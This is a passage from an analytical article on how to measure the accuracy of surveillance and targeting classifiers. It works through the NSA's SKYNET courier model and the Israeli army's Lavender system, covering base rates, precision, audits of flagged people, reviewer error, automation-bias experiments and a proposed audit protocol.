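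Suppose the NSA had tasked 4.2% of the people who often travelled on certain routes. A program that picked 500 of these travellers at random would find 21 tasked selectors on average, as many as the forest found, even though it could not distinguish couriers from other travellers.

Tasking is also a very broad category. An expected 0.13 in 100 means the NSA had tasked about 0.13% of the selectors it was comparing. If this share applied to all 55 million, there would be about 70,000 tasked selectors, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could have had. Most tasked selectors must have been of interest for some other reason.

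The check shows that analysts who started at the top of the list would find phones of interest to their colleagues much more often than by chance. The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to ordinary travellers.

The researchers could have learned more by sorting the 21 phones by why the agency had tasked them. A phone tasked because an informant had named its user as a courier would be real evidence for the model, while one tasked because of its route would provide almost no evidence. They could also have counted the tasked selectors among 500 phones that travelled as much as the top scorers. The table does not give the count for the average-profile detectors, so readers cannot tell whether the forest outperformed a much cruder method on this measure.

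### A better test with the same data

The NSA could have run a more informative test with the same seven couriers and 55 million selectors. The researchers would follow the principle in Baygin and colleagues and base the test on the task the agency would face in practice, which was to find an unknown courier in a later month among everyone else's phones.

The researchers would first group the seven pairs by user, handset, shared journeys and how the agency had found them, and then hold out one whole group at a time. This might leave only three or four groups, and the results would probably look worse, but they would show how the model performs on couriers it had not been trained on. The researchers would also have to remove any extra labels connected to the held-out group from the training data. To imitate later use, they would train on records up to a certain date and score the held-out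 couriers on records from the following month. They would report phones that had gone silent by then separately, because in practice the agency would also lose couriers who change phones.

Adding more negatives would take almost no effort. The researchers could train on 100,000 random selectors and test on a million others, so that a false alarm rate of 0.008% would be based on about 80 flagged selectors instead of 8. They would also need a separate test on phones that travel as much as the couriers' phones. If the forest flagged 0.18% of random selectors but 20% of frequent travellers, it would mainly be detecting travel. Comparing the forest with a very simple method, such as ranking phones by the number of towers they visited, would also help to reveal this. The average profile was too weak to be a useful comparison.

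The researchers could use nested cross-validation to choose fairly among several versions of the model. In each round, they would choose a version by running a second cross-validation on the remaining couriers, then test it on the held-out one. By the formula in Baygin and colleagues, six versions and seven separate couriers would require 7 × (6 × 6 + 1) = 259 training runs, which is feasible for an agency that can score 55 million phones. But the six couriers remaining in each round are too few to choose a version reliably. It would be simpler to commit to one version in advance and label the results of all the others as exploratory.

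The researchers should then report the rank of every held-out courier. From these seven numbers, readers could calculate the miss rate at any threshold, the mean reciprocal rank and how much each figure depends on any one courier. Finally, the researchers should stop changing the model and wait for the agency to identify new couriers through informants, captured documents or other sources unrelated to phone records. For each new courier, they would look up the score his phone had received before anyone suspected him. If the model had flagged 10 of the first 20, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 27% to 73%.

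## Turning error rates into numbers of people

The NSA ran its courier model on about 55 million selectors. At a false alarm rate of 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag 99,000 of them (0.0018 × 55,000,000). The random forest trained with extra labels had a rate of 0.008%, which gives 4,400. Both figures are counts of phone identifiers, not people.

### Where the figure of 15,000 comes from

Ars Technica and the Guardian also printed a figure of 15,000, which many writers have repeated. It is 0.008% of Pakistan's whole population of about 182 million, which includes small children and other people without phones. The NSA scored fewer than a third as many selectors, and someone whose phone it never scored cannot be a false alarm. The correct figure, 0.008% of the scored selectors, is 4,400.

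SiliconANGLE (2016) made a different mistake by pairing the 0.008% rate with the figure of 99,000, which belongs to the 0.18% rate. Readers can catch this kind of error by dividing the number flagged by the number scored.

Neither 99,000 nor 4,400 is an estimate of deaths. Popular Science put the total killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994. Even if all of them had been on the list of 99,000, the strikes would have killed only about 4% of the people on it.

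### How many flagged phones belonged to couriers

Popular Science also described all 99,000 matches as false positives. This is slightly wrong, because the NSA researchers only assumed that the random selectors in their test were non-targets. The 99,000 is therefore an estimate of the total number of people flagged, including any undiscovered couriers.

Since the researchers set the threshold to miss half of the known couriers, a rough estimate of precision is:

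precision ≈ (0.5 × number of courier phones) ÷ number of phones flagged

| Courier phones among the 55 million | Courier phones flagged | Precision with 99,000 flagged | Precision with 4,400 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 57% |

Nobody outside the agency knows which row is closest to the truth. The agency probably didn't know either, because it built the model to find couriers it had not yet identified. The last row is the least plausible, since al-Qaeda's senior leaders were in hiding and seem unlikely to have used thousands of couriers, but this is a guess. At the 0.18% rate, it hardly matters which row is right, because precision is very low in all of them. At the 0.008% rate, the list could be almost entirely wrong or mostly right, depending on which row is right.

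The table also relies on two assumptions about the test:

- The model finds half of the unknown couriers, as it did with the known ones. With only seven known couriers, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For 1,000 courier phones and 4,400 flags, precision would then be between 2% and 20%.
- The random selectors in the test scored like the rest of the 55 million. The 0.008% rate comes from only eight flagged selectors, so the number flagged in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. With 1,000 courier phones and 50% recall, precision would be between 6% and 26%.

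The NSA had scored all 55 million selectors, so it could have counted exactly how many were flagged, but it could not have counted the couriers.

The leaked slides do not show that the NSA researchers behind SKYNET committed the base-rate fallacy, which is to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (The Reasoner, 2016) attributes SKYNET's mistakes to this fallacy, but acknowledges that the slides may be a very incomplete fragment. The researchers never stated what share of the flagged phones belonged to couriers, and The Intercept's copy of the deck shows that they also measured "tasked precision at 100", the share of the top 100 already marked for surveillance. That is a poor substitute for precision, but people who had forgotten about precision would not have measured it.

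### Scoring a group already under suspicion

An agency can raise the base rate by scoring only people who are more likely than average to be couriers, such as contacts of known suspects. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds that a flagged phone is a courier's = (courier phones ÷ other phones) × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, and that 200 of these are among 50,000 phones that have been in contact with a suspect. One phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier in the whole population, compared with one in 250 in the smaller group. If recall is 50% and the false alarm rate is 0.18%, the model will flag 100 courier phones and about 90 others in the smaller group. Its precision there is 53%, compared with 0.5% for the whole population.

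This result is too optimistic because the 0.18% rate comes from random Pakistani phones. A suspect's innocent contacts include relatives, drivers, traders and reporters, who may travel the same roads as couriers and call the same people. If 5% of them score above the threshold, the model will flag 2,490 innocent people's phones and precision will be 4%, which is still eight times the precision of searching everyone. The slides do not give a false alarm rate for contacts of suspects, but the NSA's early detectors did much worse against more realistic non-targets.

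Some features also become less useful. If everyone in the group has been in contact with a suspect, contact with suspects no longer helps tell couriers from other people. An evaluator therefore has to measure both recall and the false alarm rate again within the group.

The smaller search also misses every courier outside the group. In the example, it finds 100 of the 1,000 courier phones, so its recall for the whole country is 10%. SKYNET was meant to find couriers that call chaining misses, so limiting the search in this way would have defeated its purpose.

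### Short lists and lower thresholds

With a fixed threshold, the number of people flagged grows with the number scored. When the NSA researchers examined their results for the whole population, they looked at the 100 or 500 highest scorers instead of everyone above a threshold. This limits the number of wrong flags to 100 or 500, but the top 500 would have contained 500 phones even if there had been no couriers in Pakistan.

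A short list can also have much lower recall than the published test suggests. The top 500 of 55 million is about 0.0009%, roughly a ninth of the 0.008% that the forest with extra labels flagged at 50% recall. On average, fewer than one random selector in a test sample of 100,000 would score that high, so the sample was too small to measure the false alarm rate for the top 500.

The test gives a rough idea of where a courier would appear in the full list. The published averages for that forest are consistent with couriers ranking 7th, 8th, 9th and 9th among the 100,000 test selectors. Each selector in the sample represents 550 in the population, so a courier with six random selectors above him in the test would have about 3,300 above him in the full list, and one with eight above him would have about 4,400. These estimates are imprecise because they depend on few selectors, but they suggest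 that an analyst who read only the top 500 might have found none of the couriers behind the 50% figure.

Lowering a threshold finds more positives but usually reduces precision. If the scores are any good, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be positives than people above it. In an invented example, a system flags 20,000 people with 90% precision, and its users then lower the threshold to flag 17,000 more, of whom 60% are positives.

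| | People | Positives | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the old threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 |

Precision for the whole list is about 76%. The list has not quite doubled, but the number of people wrongly flagged has more than quadrupled. An official deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the 60% figure, because it describes the people whom this would add. An official who relied on the old figure of 90% would expect 3,700 wrong flags on the longer list instead of 8,800. The total number of people on the longer list matches the number Lavender reportedly marked, and officers said that the army moved its threshold, but the other figures do not describe the real system.

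### The argument that terrorists are too rare to find

Some critics conclude from base-rate arithmetic that data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, cannot work for counterterrorism. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, argued this in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), on his blog Schneier on Security. He imagined a system that sifts through a trillion events a year, such as phone calls and purchases, to find ten real plots. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day. Even at 0.0001%, they would face about 2,750 false alarms a day.

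These totals are so high partly because Schneier counts events. One person makes thousands of calls and purchases a year, and an agency that scores people would not open a new investigation for each call or purchase. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) cites a calculation that counts people instead. In it, a system with 99% accuracy searches the US population for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 and identifies about 3 million people as potential terrorists.

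Their other main objection is that terrorism offers too few examples to learn from. Companies that detect credit card fraud train their models on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen every few years and differ from one another. SKYNET's task was easier in one respect, because couriers travel and make calls repeatedly and each leaves a long record, but there were still only seven known examples.

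Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt, made soon after the 2001 attacks by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. He searched records on people in America for characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including religion and ethnicity. His list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong, but that alone does not show the method was useless, because five in 1,200 is tens of thousands of times better than random selection. Their better objection is that Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so his list is weak evidence that he could have found the hijackers beforehand.

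### The case for ranking people anyway

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered these critics before a US Senate committee. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, argued that a system can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong, provided that it directs scarce analysts to better leads. The relevant measure is lift, which compares the share of positives among flagged people with their share in the population:

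lift = precision ÷ base rate = recall ÷ share of the population flagged

Unlike precision, lift can be calculated without knowing how many couriers there are. SKYNET's published results imply a lift of about 280 at the 0.18% false-alarm rate (0.5 ÷ 0.0018) and 6,250 at the 0.008% rate. Both figures are uncertain because the test used only seven couriers, but it supports a claim about lift much better than one about precision. The data-mining blog Abbott Analytics (2010) quotes an unnamed NSA data miner who made the same argument informally. The data miner said, "Frankly, we'll probably be wrong 99 percent of the time", but argued that being right 1% of the time was far better than guessing at random.

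Random guessing is a very weak baseline, however. Jonas and Harper compare data mining with following up known suspects. Two of the hijackers were already suspects and were living in the United States under their own names, with a listing in the San Diego phone book. False leads take analysts' time away from cases like theirs. A fair test of a ranking would therefore compare how many real positives analysts find per hour with it and with their best existing method. Daniel Tunkelang raised the same question in *NRC Report*, where he discussed a 2008 report by the US National Research Council. He wrote that the council's report concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". That conclusion weighs strongly against letting a program decide who is a terrorist, but it does not rule out using one to decide whose file an analyst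 reads first.

The two sides are closer on this narrower use. Taipale wanted to restrict data mining to investigation, with no serious consequences following automatically from a match. He also quoted Jonas, who had written in March 2006 that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which subjects to pursue first when a government has too many. But Jonas was discussing people the government already had a reason to look at, such as those with expired visas, and not a whole population.

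Whether a classifier is precise enough depends on what happens to the people it flags. *Terrorists, Data, Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006), on Schneier's blog, includes a calculation in which a surveillance system identifies 90% of terrorists in the United States and wrongly flags 3,000 innocent people. The resulting precision is 23%, which implies that there are 1,000 terrorists and that the system finds 900 of them. The calculation's conclusion is that such surveillance is "useless for finding terrorists". But for an agency that checked each person, a list of 3,900 people that included 900 terrorists would be an extraordinarily good set of leads. If the agency instead attacked everyone on the list, it would attack 3,000 innocent people.

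The same approach gives a rough estimate of the review workload for SKYNET. If there were 1,000 courier phones, analysts would have to review about 9 phones for each one they found at the 0.008% rate, and about 200 at the 0.18% rate. With only 100 courier phones, they would have to review about 90 or 2,000. At an hour per phone, reviewing all 4,400 phones flagged at the lower rate would take one analyst between two and three years, a workload a large agency could easily handle. This assumes that an analyst can recognise a courier after an hour's review. Review also harms the innocent people on the list, because strangers read their records and may move on to more intrusive surveillance. It is reversible only if analysts drop the people they cannot connect to anything.

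Taipale proposed several rounds of screening to reduce the number of innocent people who reach the intrusive stages. In his example, a classifier that is 99.9% accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists. It finds 2,997 of them but also flags about 300,000 innocent people. If a second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 300 innocent people will remain on the list and precision will rise from 1% to 91%. But if the second test uses similar data, as the follow-up checks in the SKYNET slides did, it may wrongly flag many of the same people. If it flags 20% of them, 60,000 will remain and precision will be below 5%. Taipale cited early research in which staged screening greatly reduced false positives, and acknowledged that real systems needed more study.

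## Checking flagged people by sample audit and individual review

Nobody outside the NSA knows SKYNET's precision, because it depends on the unknown number of couriers. An agency can estimate precision without guessing the base rate by establishing the truth about a random sample from its real list of flagged people and calculating the share it flagged correctly. The agency can also review every flagged person before it acts, which is supposed to remove the mistakes that a sample audit only measures. According to Israeli officers, the army treated a good audit of Lavender as a reason to stop reviewing people carefully.

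### The reported audit of Lavender

The officers told +972 Magazine that the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its sweeping use. From that point, sources said, officers were essentially expected to treat its output as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind it. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same testimony, attributes the check to Unit 8200, which developed Lavender. Neither account gives the exact sample size or describes the evidence the staff used.

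In some ways this was a better check than any in the SKYNET slides. During the war, the staff randomly sampled the output that the army intended to use in it, so no one could pick the easy cases. The NSA researchers had only seven known couriers to test against and a count of top scorers whom the agency was already watching.

Several hundred files are also enough for a fairly precise estimate. If the staff judged 270 of 300 people to be correct matches, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 86% to 93%. If that range held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak, roughly 2,500 to 5,200 of them would have been mistakes. With 450 correct out of 500, the range would be about 2,800 to 4,800, so a larger sample would have added little. The more serious doubts are about who was in the sample and how the reviewers decided who was a correct match.

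### What the 90% figure leaves out

A sample of flagged people cannot be used to estimate recall, because it excludes the militants Lavender missed. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so roughly 2.26 million were unmarked. If staff had also checked 300 of these at random and found no militants, militants could still have made up as much as 1% of the unmarked population, or about 22,600 people. Sampling people just below the threshold, where missed militants should be most common, would be a more efficient way to find them, but it would still overlook any with very low scores.

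The figure also concerns "affiliation with Hamas", which can include people outside its military wing. A rough comparison with outside estimates suggests that this matters. The Guardian reports that before the war the United States and Israel put the military wing's membership at about 25,000 to 30,000. If 90% of the 37,000 people marked had belonged to a military wing, that would be 33,300 people. Even if Lavender had found all of 30,000 Hamas fighters, they would have made up only 81% of the list, and another 3,300 people would have had to come from Palestinian Islamic Jihad's military wing. That is possible, and 90% precision would have been easier to reach if the two military wings had 47,653 active members, as an Israeli database lists. But if the pre-war estimate was about right, 90% precision for military membership would have required almost perfect recall.

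Overall precision can also be high when part of the list is much less accurate. Suppose 80% of the people on a list have high scores, and 96% of them are correct matches. The other 20% have lower scores, and only 66% of them are correct matches. Overall precision is then 90%. A random sample of 300 would include only about 60 people from the lower-scoring group, too few to measure that group's precision to within ten percentage points.

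The army reportedly changed the list after the check. B., the senior officer, told +972 Magazine that on days when too few people had ratings high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said commanders were shouting for more targets. The 90% figure does not cover the people added by lowering the threshold. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 also refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first few weeks. Some of these changes may have come after the audit.

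The army also began tracking more people for attack. Sources told +972 Magazine that in the first two weeks officers entered several thousand people into the programs that detected when someone had come home. These included all members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Tens of thousands of others marked by Lavender followed a few weeks later. One source said he once added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

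The officers disagree about when most of this happened. E., another intelligence source, said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, much of this bombing happened before the audit that supposedly justified it. If most of the growth came weeks later, the army was relying on an audit of an earlier list.

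Any change to the threshold, the definition, the algorithm or the population calls for a new audit, because it can change the share of mistakes. After lowering a threshold, staff can sample only the people the change added, and at two hours a file, fifteen analysts could review 300 files in a week. An army that wants more targets the same day will not wait a week, so it should audit the lower scores in advance. Commanders would then know the precision at each threshold before they came under pressure to lower it.

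### When the reviewers are wrong

A sample audit measures how often reviewers agree with the classifier. Their judgement is the reference standard, meaning the best available substitute for the truth, but it also contains errors. Staff in Israel could not visit people in Gaza and ask what they did, so they presumably worked from intelligence files. If those files contained the same phone records that had caused the model's errors, the reviewers may have made the same errors.

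The effect depends on three numbers. Let p be the true precision, a the share of correct matches that reviewers accept, and b the share of wrong matches that they also accept. The precision that the audit reports is:

measured precision = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose only 70% of the people on a list are true matches, and the reviewers accept 98% of true matches and 70% of false ones. The audit then reports 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.896, or about 90%. An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the equation for the true value:

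p = (measured precision − b) ÷ (a − b)

The table applies this correction to a measured precision of 90%, with reviewers who accept 98% of true matches.

| Wrong matches that reviewers accept | True precision | Mistakes among 37,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 3,400 |
| 30% | 88% | 4,400 |
| 50% | 83% | 6,200 |
| 70% | 71% | 10,600 |
| 80% | 56% | 16,400 |

Lenient reviewers also make the estimate less certain, because the correction divides by the small difference between a and b. If reviewers accept 70% of wrong matches, an interval of 86% to 93% for measured precision becomes about 57% to 82% for true precision. If they accepted true and wrong matches equally often, the audit would give no information about true precision.

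Strict reviewers cause the opposite error. If they accepted only 92% of true matches and 5% of false ones, a measured precision of 90% would mean the list was about 98% correct. Reviewers might be this strict if they demanded strong evidence about junior men on whom the army had little information.

The treatment of unresolved cases can matter just as much. Suppose reviewers confirm 220 of 300 people, clear 20 and cannot decide about the other 60. An agency that drops the undecided cases will report a precision of 92%. If it counts them as mistakes, it will report 73%, and if it counts them as correct, 93%. An accurate report would give the range from 73% to 93%. Neither published account of the Lavender audit explains how the staff handled such cases.

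No public source gives a or b for Lavender's reviewers. The army could have estimated them by adding to the reviewers' caseload some files of people whose status it had already established by other means. Without that step, the 90% figure measures only how often the staff agreed with the system.

### Reviewing every match

Reviewing each flagged person could in principle correct a bad list. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF says that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in IDF directives.

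B., by contrast, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender and handled dozens a day. He checked only whether the person was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to B., officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped when the system kept "getting it right".

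In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post article and write that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both explanations could be true, since commanders who accept a known error rate may also see little point in careful checks. B. was also describing his own work. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army seems to have used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

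The IDF's rule and B.'s practice may also have applied to different targets. Another source told +972 Magazine that verifying the information was worth an officer's time if the target was a senior commander, but not if he was a junior militant. Records could settle much of the dispute if they showed how long each file was open, which sources the analyst consulted and how many people the analyst rejected.

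The effect of a review depends on the same quantities as the audit, where a and b are now the shares of true and false matches that reviewers pass on for attack:

precision after review = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If 90% of the people on a list are militants, all of them men, and 95% of those wrongly flagged are also men, checking that each person is male raises precision from 90% to about 90.5%. On a list of 37,000, the check would remove 185 of 3,700 mistakes and leave 3,515. The table uses invented rates to compare this check with two other kinds of review.

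| Review | True matches passed | Wrong matches passed | Precision if 90% before | Precision if 70% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the target is a man | 100% | 95% | 90.5% | 71% |
| Reread the records that the model used | 98% | 70% | 93% | 77% |
| Look for evidence from other sources | 90% | 10% | 99% | 95% |

A review is useful only if it draws on evidence that the model did not use and that differs between true and false matches. The target's voice may well have been new evidence, but checking that it was male would catch few errors if, as is likely, nearly everyone Lavender wrongly marked was a man. The check would also miss most errors from shared phones, which B. considered the most common kind, because in his examples the phone had passed to another man. Membership records, an informant's report or the content of a conversation would be more likely to distinguish a fighter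 from his brother.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. A more careful review, at an hour each, would take a hundred analysts working twelve-hour days about a month. The officer who defended relying on Lavender for junior militants said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". But the army did not have to attack people faster than it could check them, and at that rate a hundred analysts could have reviewed about 8,400 people a week.

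The rejection rate is a simple measure of whether review is working. If an audit finds that 10% of a list is wrong and reviewers then reject only 0.5% of the people on it, they are missing at least 95% of the mistakes. An oversight body can ask for both numbers without seeing the names on the list.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may defer to the machine even when they have good evidence that contradicts it. This tendency to rely too much on automated advice is called automation bias. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* on the IDF's use of AI names it as a notable challenge. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Recent experiments with soldiers and officer cadets have found less automation bias than many critics of military AI expected.

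Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from three visible features. After most answers, they received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier pictures, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These figures adjust for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

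The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, and three years of rapid change in AI separated the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That is probably an overstatement, because the advice was right in only about half of the trials and the 45% apparently includes people who kept their first answer because it was already correct.

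Another of their results is more worrying for Lavender. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they heard it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible, but it means that announcing 90% accuracy can make officers less likely to question a match. If the audit behind that figure was too lenient, its error then carries over into the individual reviews.

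*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the largest study, a set of experiments that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The team tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

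These results count against the assumption that soldiers will always defer to a machine. However, they measure how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. If more detail makes reviewers trust an AI as much as a human analyst, it may lead them to approve wrong matches as well as right ones. A reader of Schneier asked how the finding fits with reports of 20-second approvals, and whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The participants also had no commander demanding more targets.

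*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports a 2024 experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating those of an AI that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. However, the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned participants that labels could be inaccurate. Participants could also see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, while an officer reviewing a name and a score has no comparable evidence to check.

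Other experiments have found strong automation bias. In the two simulations in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then received random feedback from a robot, which reduced their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than as an enemy, which suggests that people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. That protection depends on people making their own judgement before they see the machine's answer.

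A medical experiment resembles the reported history of Lavender more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If Lavender's auditors could see that the system had marked every person in their sample, it would not be surprising for them to accept 70% of wrong matches.

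B.'s account has the same sequence of early successes followed by less checking. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Human review may therefore fail to catch the last few mistakes of a good classifier, because reviewers expect mistakes less when they are rare.

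Training may reduce the problem, but an agency should measure its effect instead of asking staff about it. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) studied how people work with AI advisers and found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation the AI gave them. Participants said they relied more on the AI when it explained itself better, but their decisions showed that they did not. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise and subject to human control and international oversight. The officers' stated views are sensible, but Hood's result is a reason for caution about relying on them, and the survey did not test whether the officers would notice a wrong recommendation.

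These studies suggest that automation bias is not inevitable. People resisted wrong advice best when they had evidence of their own and had already formed a view. By the officers' account, those who approved Lavender's targets had neither. They also had a more direct reason to accept its output, because the army had effectively told them to. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that procedures can require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers would not correct such procedures.

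### The statistical rule and the grieving soldier

Some officers defended relying on Lavender. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. He said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly". Another user said that even when an officer did not know whether the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine".

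B.'s argument has some support. Hood notes that statistical rules have outperformed experts' subjective predictions in many settings since the 1950s. A rule gives the same data the same score every time, while an exhausted or vengeful officer may not. A reader commenting on Schneier's post cites tables in the Israeli study as showing that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is accurate, it supports B.'s worry about grieving soldiers.

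Multiple sources told The Guardian that in previous wars, officers discussed whether someone was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. A fair comparison would set Lavender against that process rather than against a single grieving soldier. The research that Hood mentions had known outcomes against which to compare both the rule and the experts. Neither +972 Magazine nor The Guardian reports such a comparison for Lavender.

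Using a machine also did not keep emotion out of the decisions. People set the threshold and lowered it under pressure from commanders. They also decided how many civilians the army could kill along with each target, and one source thought this policy "had an element of revenge". A machine ranking limits how much an angry officer can change the order of the list, but he can still choose how far down it to go.

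A rule makes the same mistakes consistently, so a model trained on civil defence workers' records will tend to flag such workers everywhere. Individual officers make mistakes too, but theirs vary more and a colleague may notice them. Another problem with saying "statistically it's fine" is that even if an audit establishes that 90% of a list is correct, it cannot show whether a particular person belongs to the other 10%. The IDF's own rules require analysts to verify each target.

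The army could have tested B.'s claim by drawing two random samples, one of people selected by Lavender and one of people selected by officers using the older procedure, and giving both to reviewers who did not know which was which. It would have needed about 430 files from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% precision. It could then have tested the two methods together, since the combination may be better than either alone if officers catch mistakes the machine makes.

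### An audit protocol

The following steps address the problems above for an agency that has a written definition of a correct match and a list of flagged people.

1. Choose reviewers from outside the team that built the classifier. They should not be analysts who have been using it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.
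2. Hide the score, and hide whether the system flagged the person at all. This works only if the reviewers' pile also contains people whom the system did not flag.
3. Give the reviewers evidence that the model did not use, and let two of them judge each file separately. They should be able to answer "undecided", and the agency should report the range that results.
4. Sample by score band. Draw enough people from each part of the list to measure its precision separately, and add a sample from just below the threshold.
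5. Plant known cases. Some should be confirmed positives. The others should be people who looked suspicious in their phone records but whom independent evidence cleared, because reviewers would find ordinary negatives too easy to reject.
6. Weight each band by its real size, and correct the results for the reviewers' mistakes on the planted cases.
7. Repeat the audit on fixed dates and after any change to the threshold, definition, algorithm or population.
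8. Write down in advance what result will stop the use of the system.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency divides a list of 37,000 people into three bands and samples 300 from each. It also plants 100 known positives and 100 known negatives. The reviewers accept 97 of the positives and 10 of the negatives.

| Score band | People | Accepted by reviewers | Corrected precision | Estimated mistakes |
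|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 285 of 300 | 98% | 230 |
| Middle | 12,000 | 264 of 300 | 90% | 1,240 |
| Low | 15,000 | 210 of 300 | 69% | 4,660 |

Overall precision is about 83%, but the low band contains three-quarters of the mistakes. If the agency raised its threshold to remove that band, the remaining 22,000 people would include about 1,470 mistakes, and precision would be 93%. A single random sample of 300 from the whole list would have given a similar overall figure but a much rougher estimate of how many mistakes were in each band.

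Adding another 300 people from below the threshold would give the reviewers 1,400 files to judge. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every file, the audit would take 5,600 hours, or about a month for 35 analysts. Later audits can be smaller because they only need to detect a change.

Stopping rules matter because an agency that wants to use a system will be tempted to test it until it passes. If the true precision is 87% and the pass mark is 90%, the system will pass an audit of 300 people by luck about 7% of the time. If the agency makes a minor adjustment after each failure and tests up to five times, the chance of passing rises to about 30%, even if none of the adjustments helps. The agency should record every audit, including the failures, and count a retest only if it has made a substantial change to the system.

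For routine monitoring, the agency could check 50 randomly chosen flagged people a week and stop if seven or more were flagged wrongly. If the reviewers make no mistakes and true precision is 95%, this rule would cause a needless stop in about 1% of weeks. If precision fell to 80%, it would trigger a stop in about 90% of weeks. After a stop, everyone flagged since the last successful audit should go back to full individual review before anyone acts on the flag.

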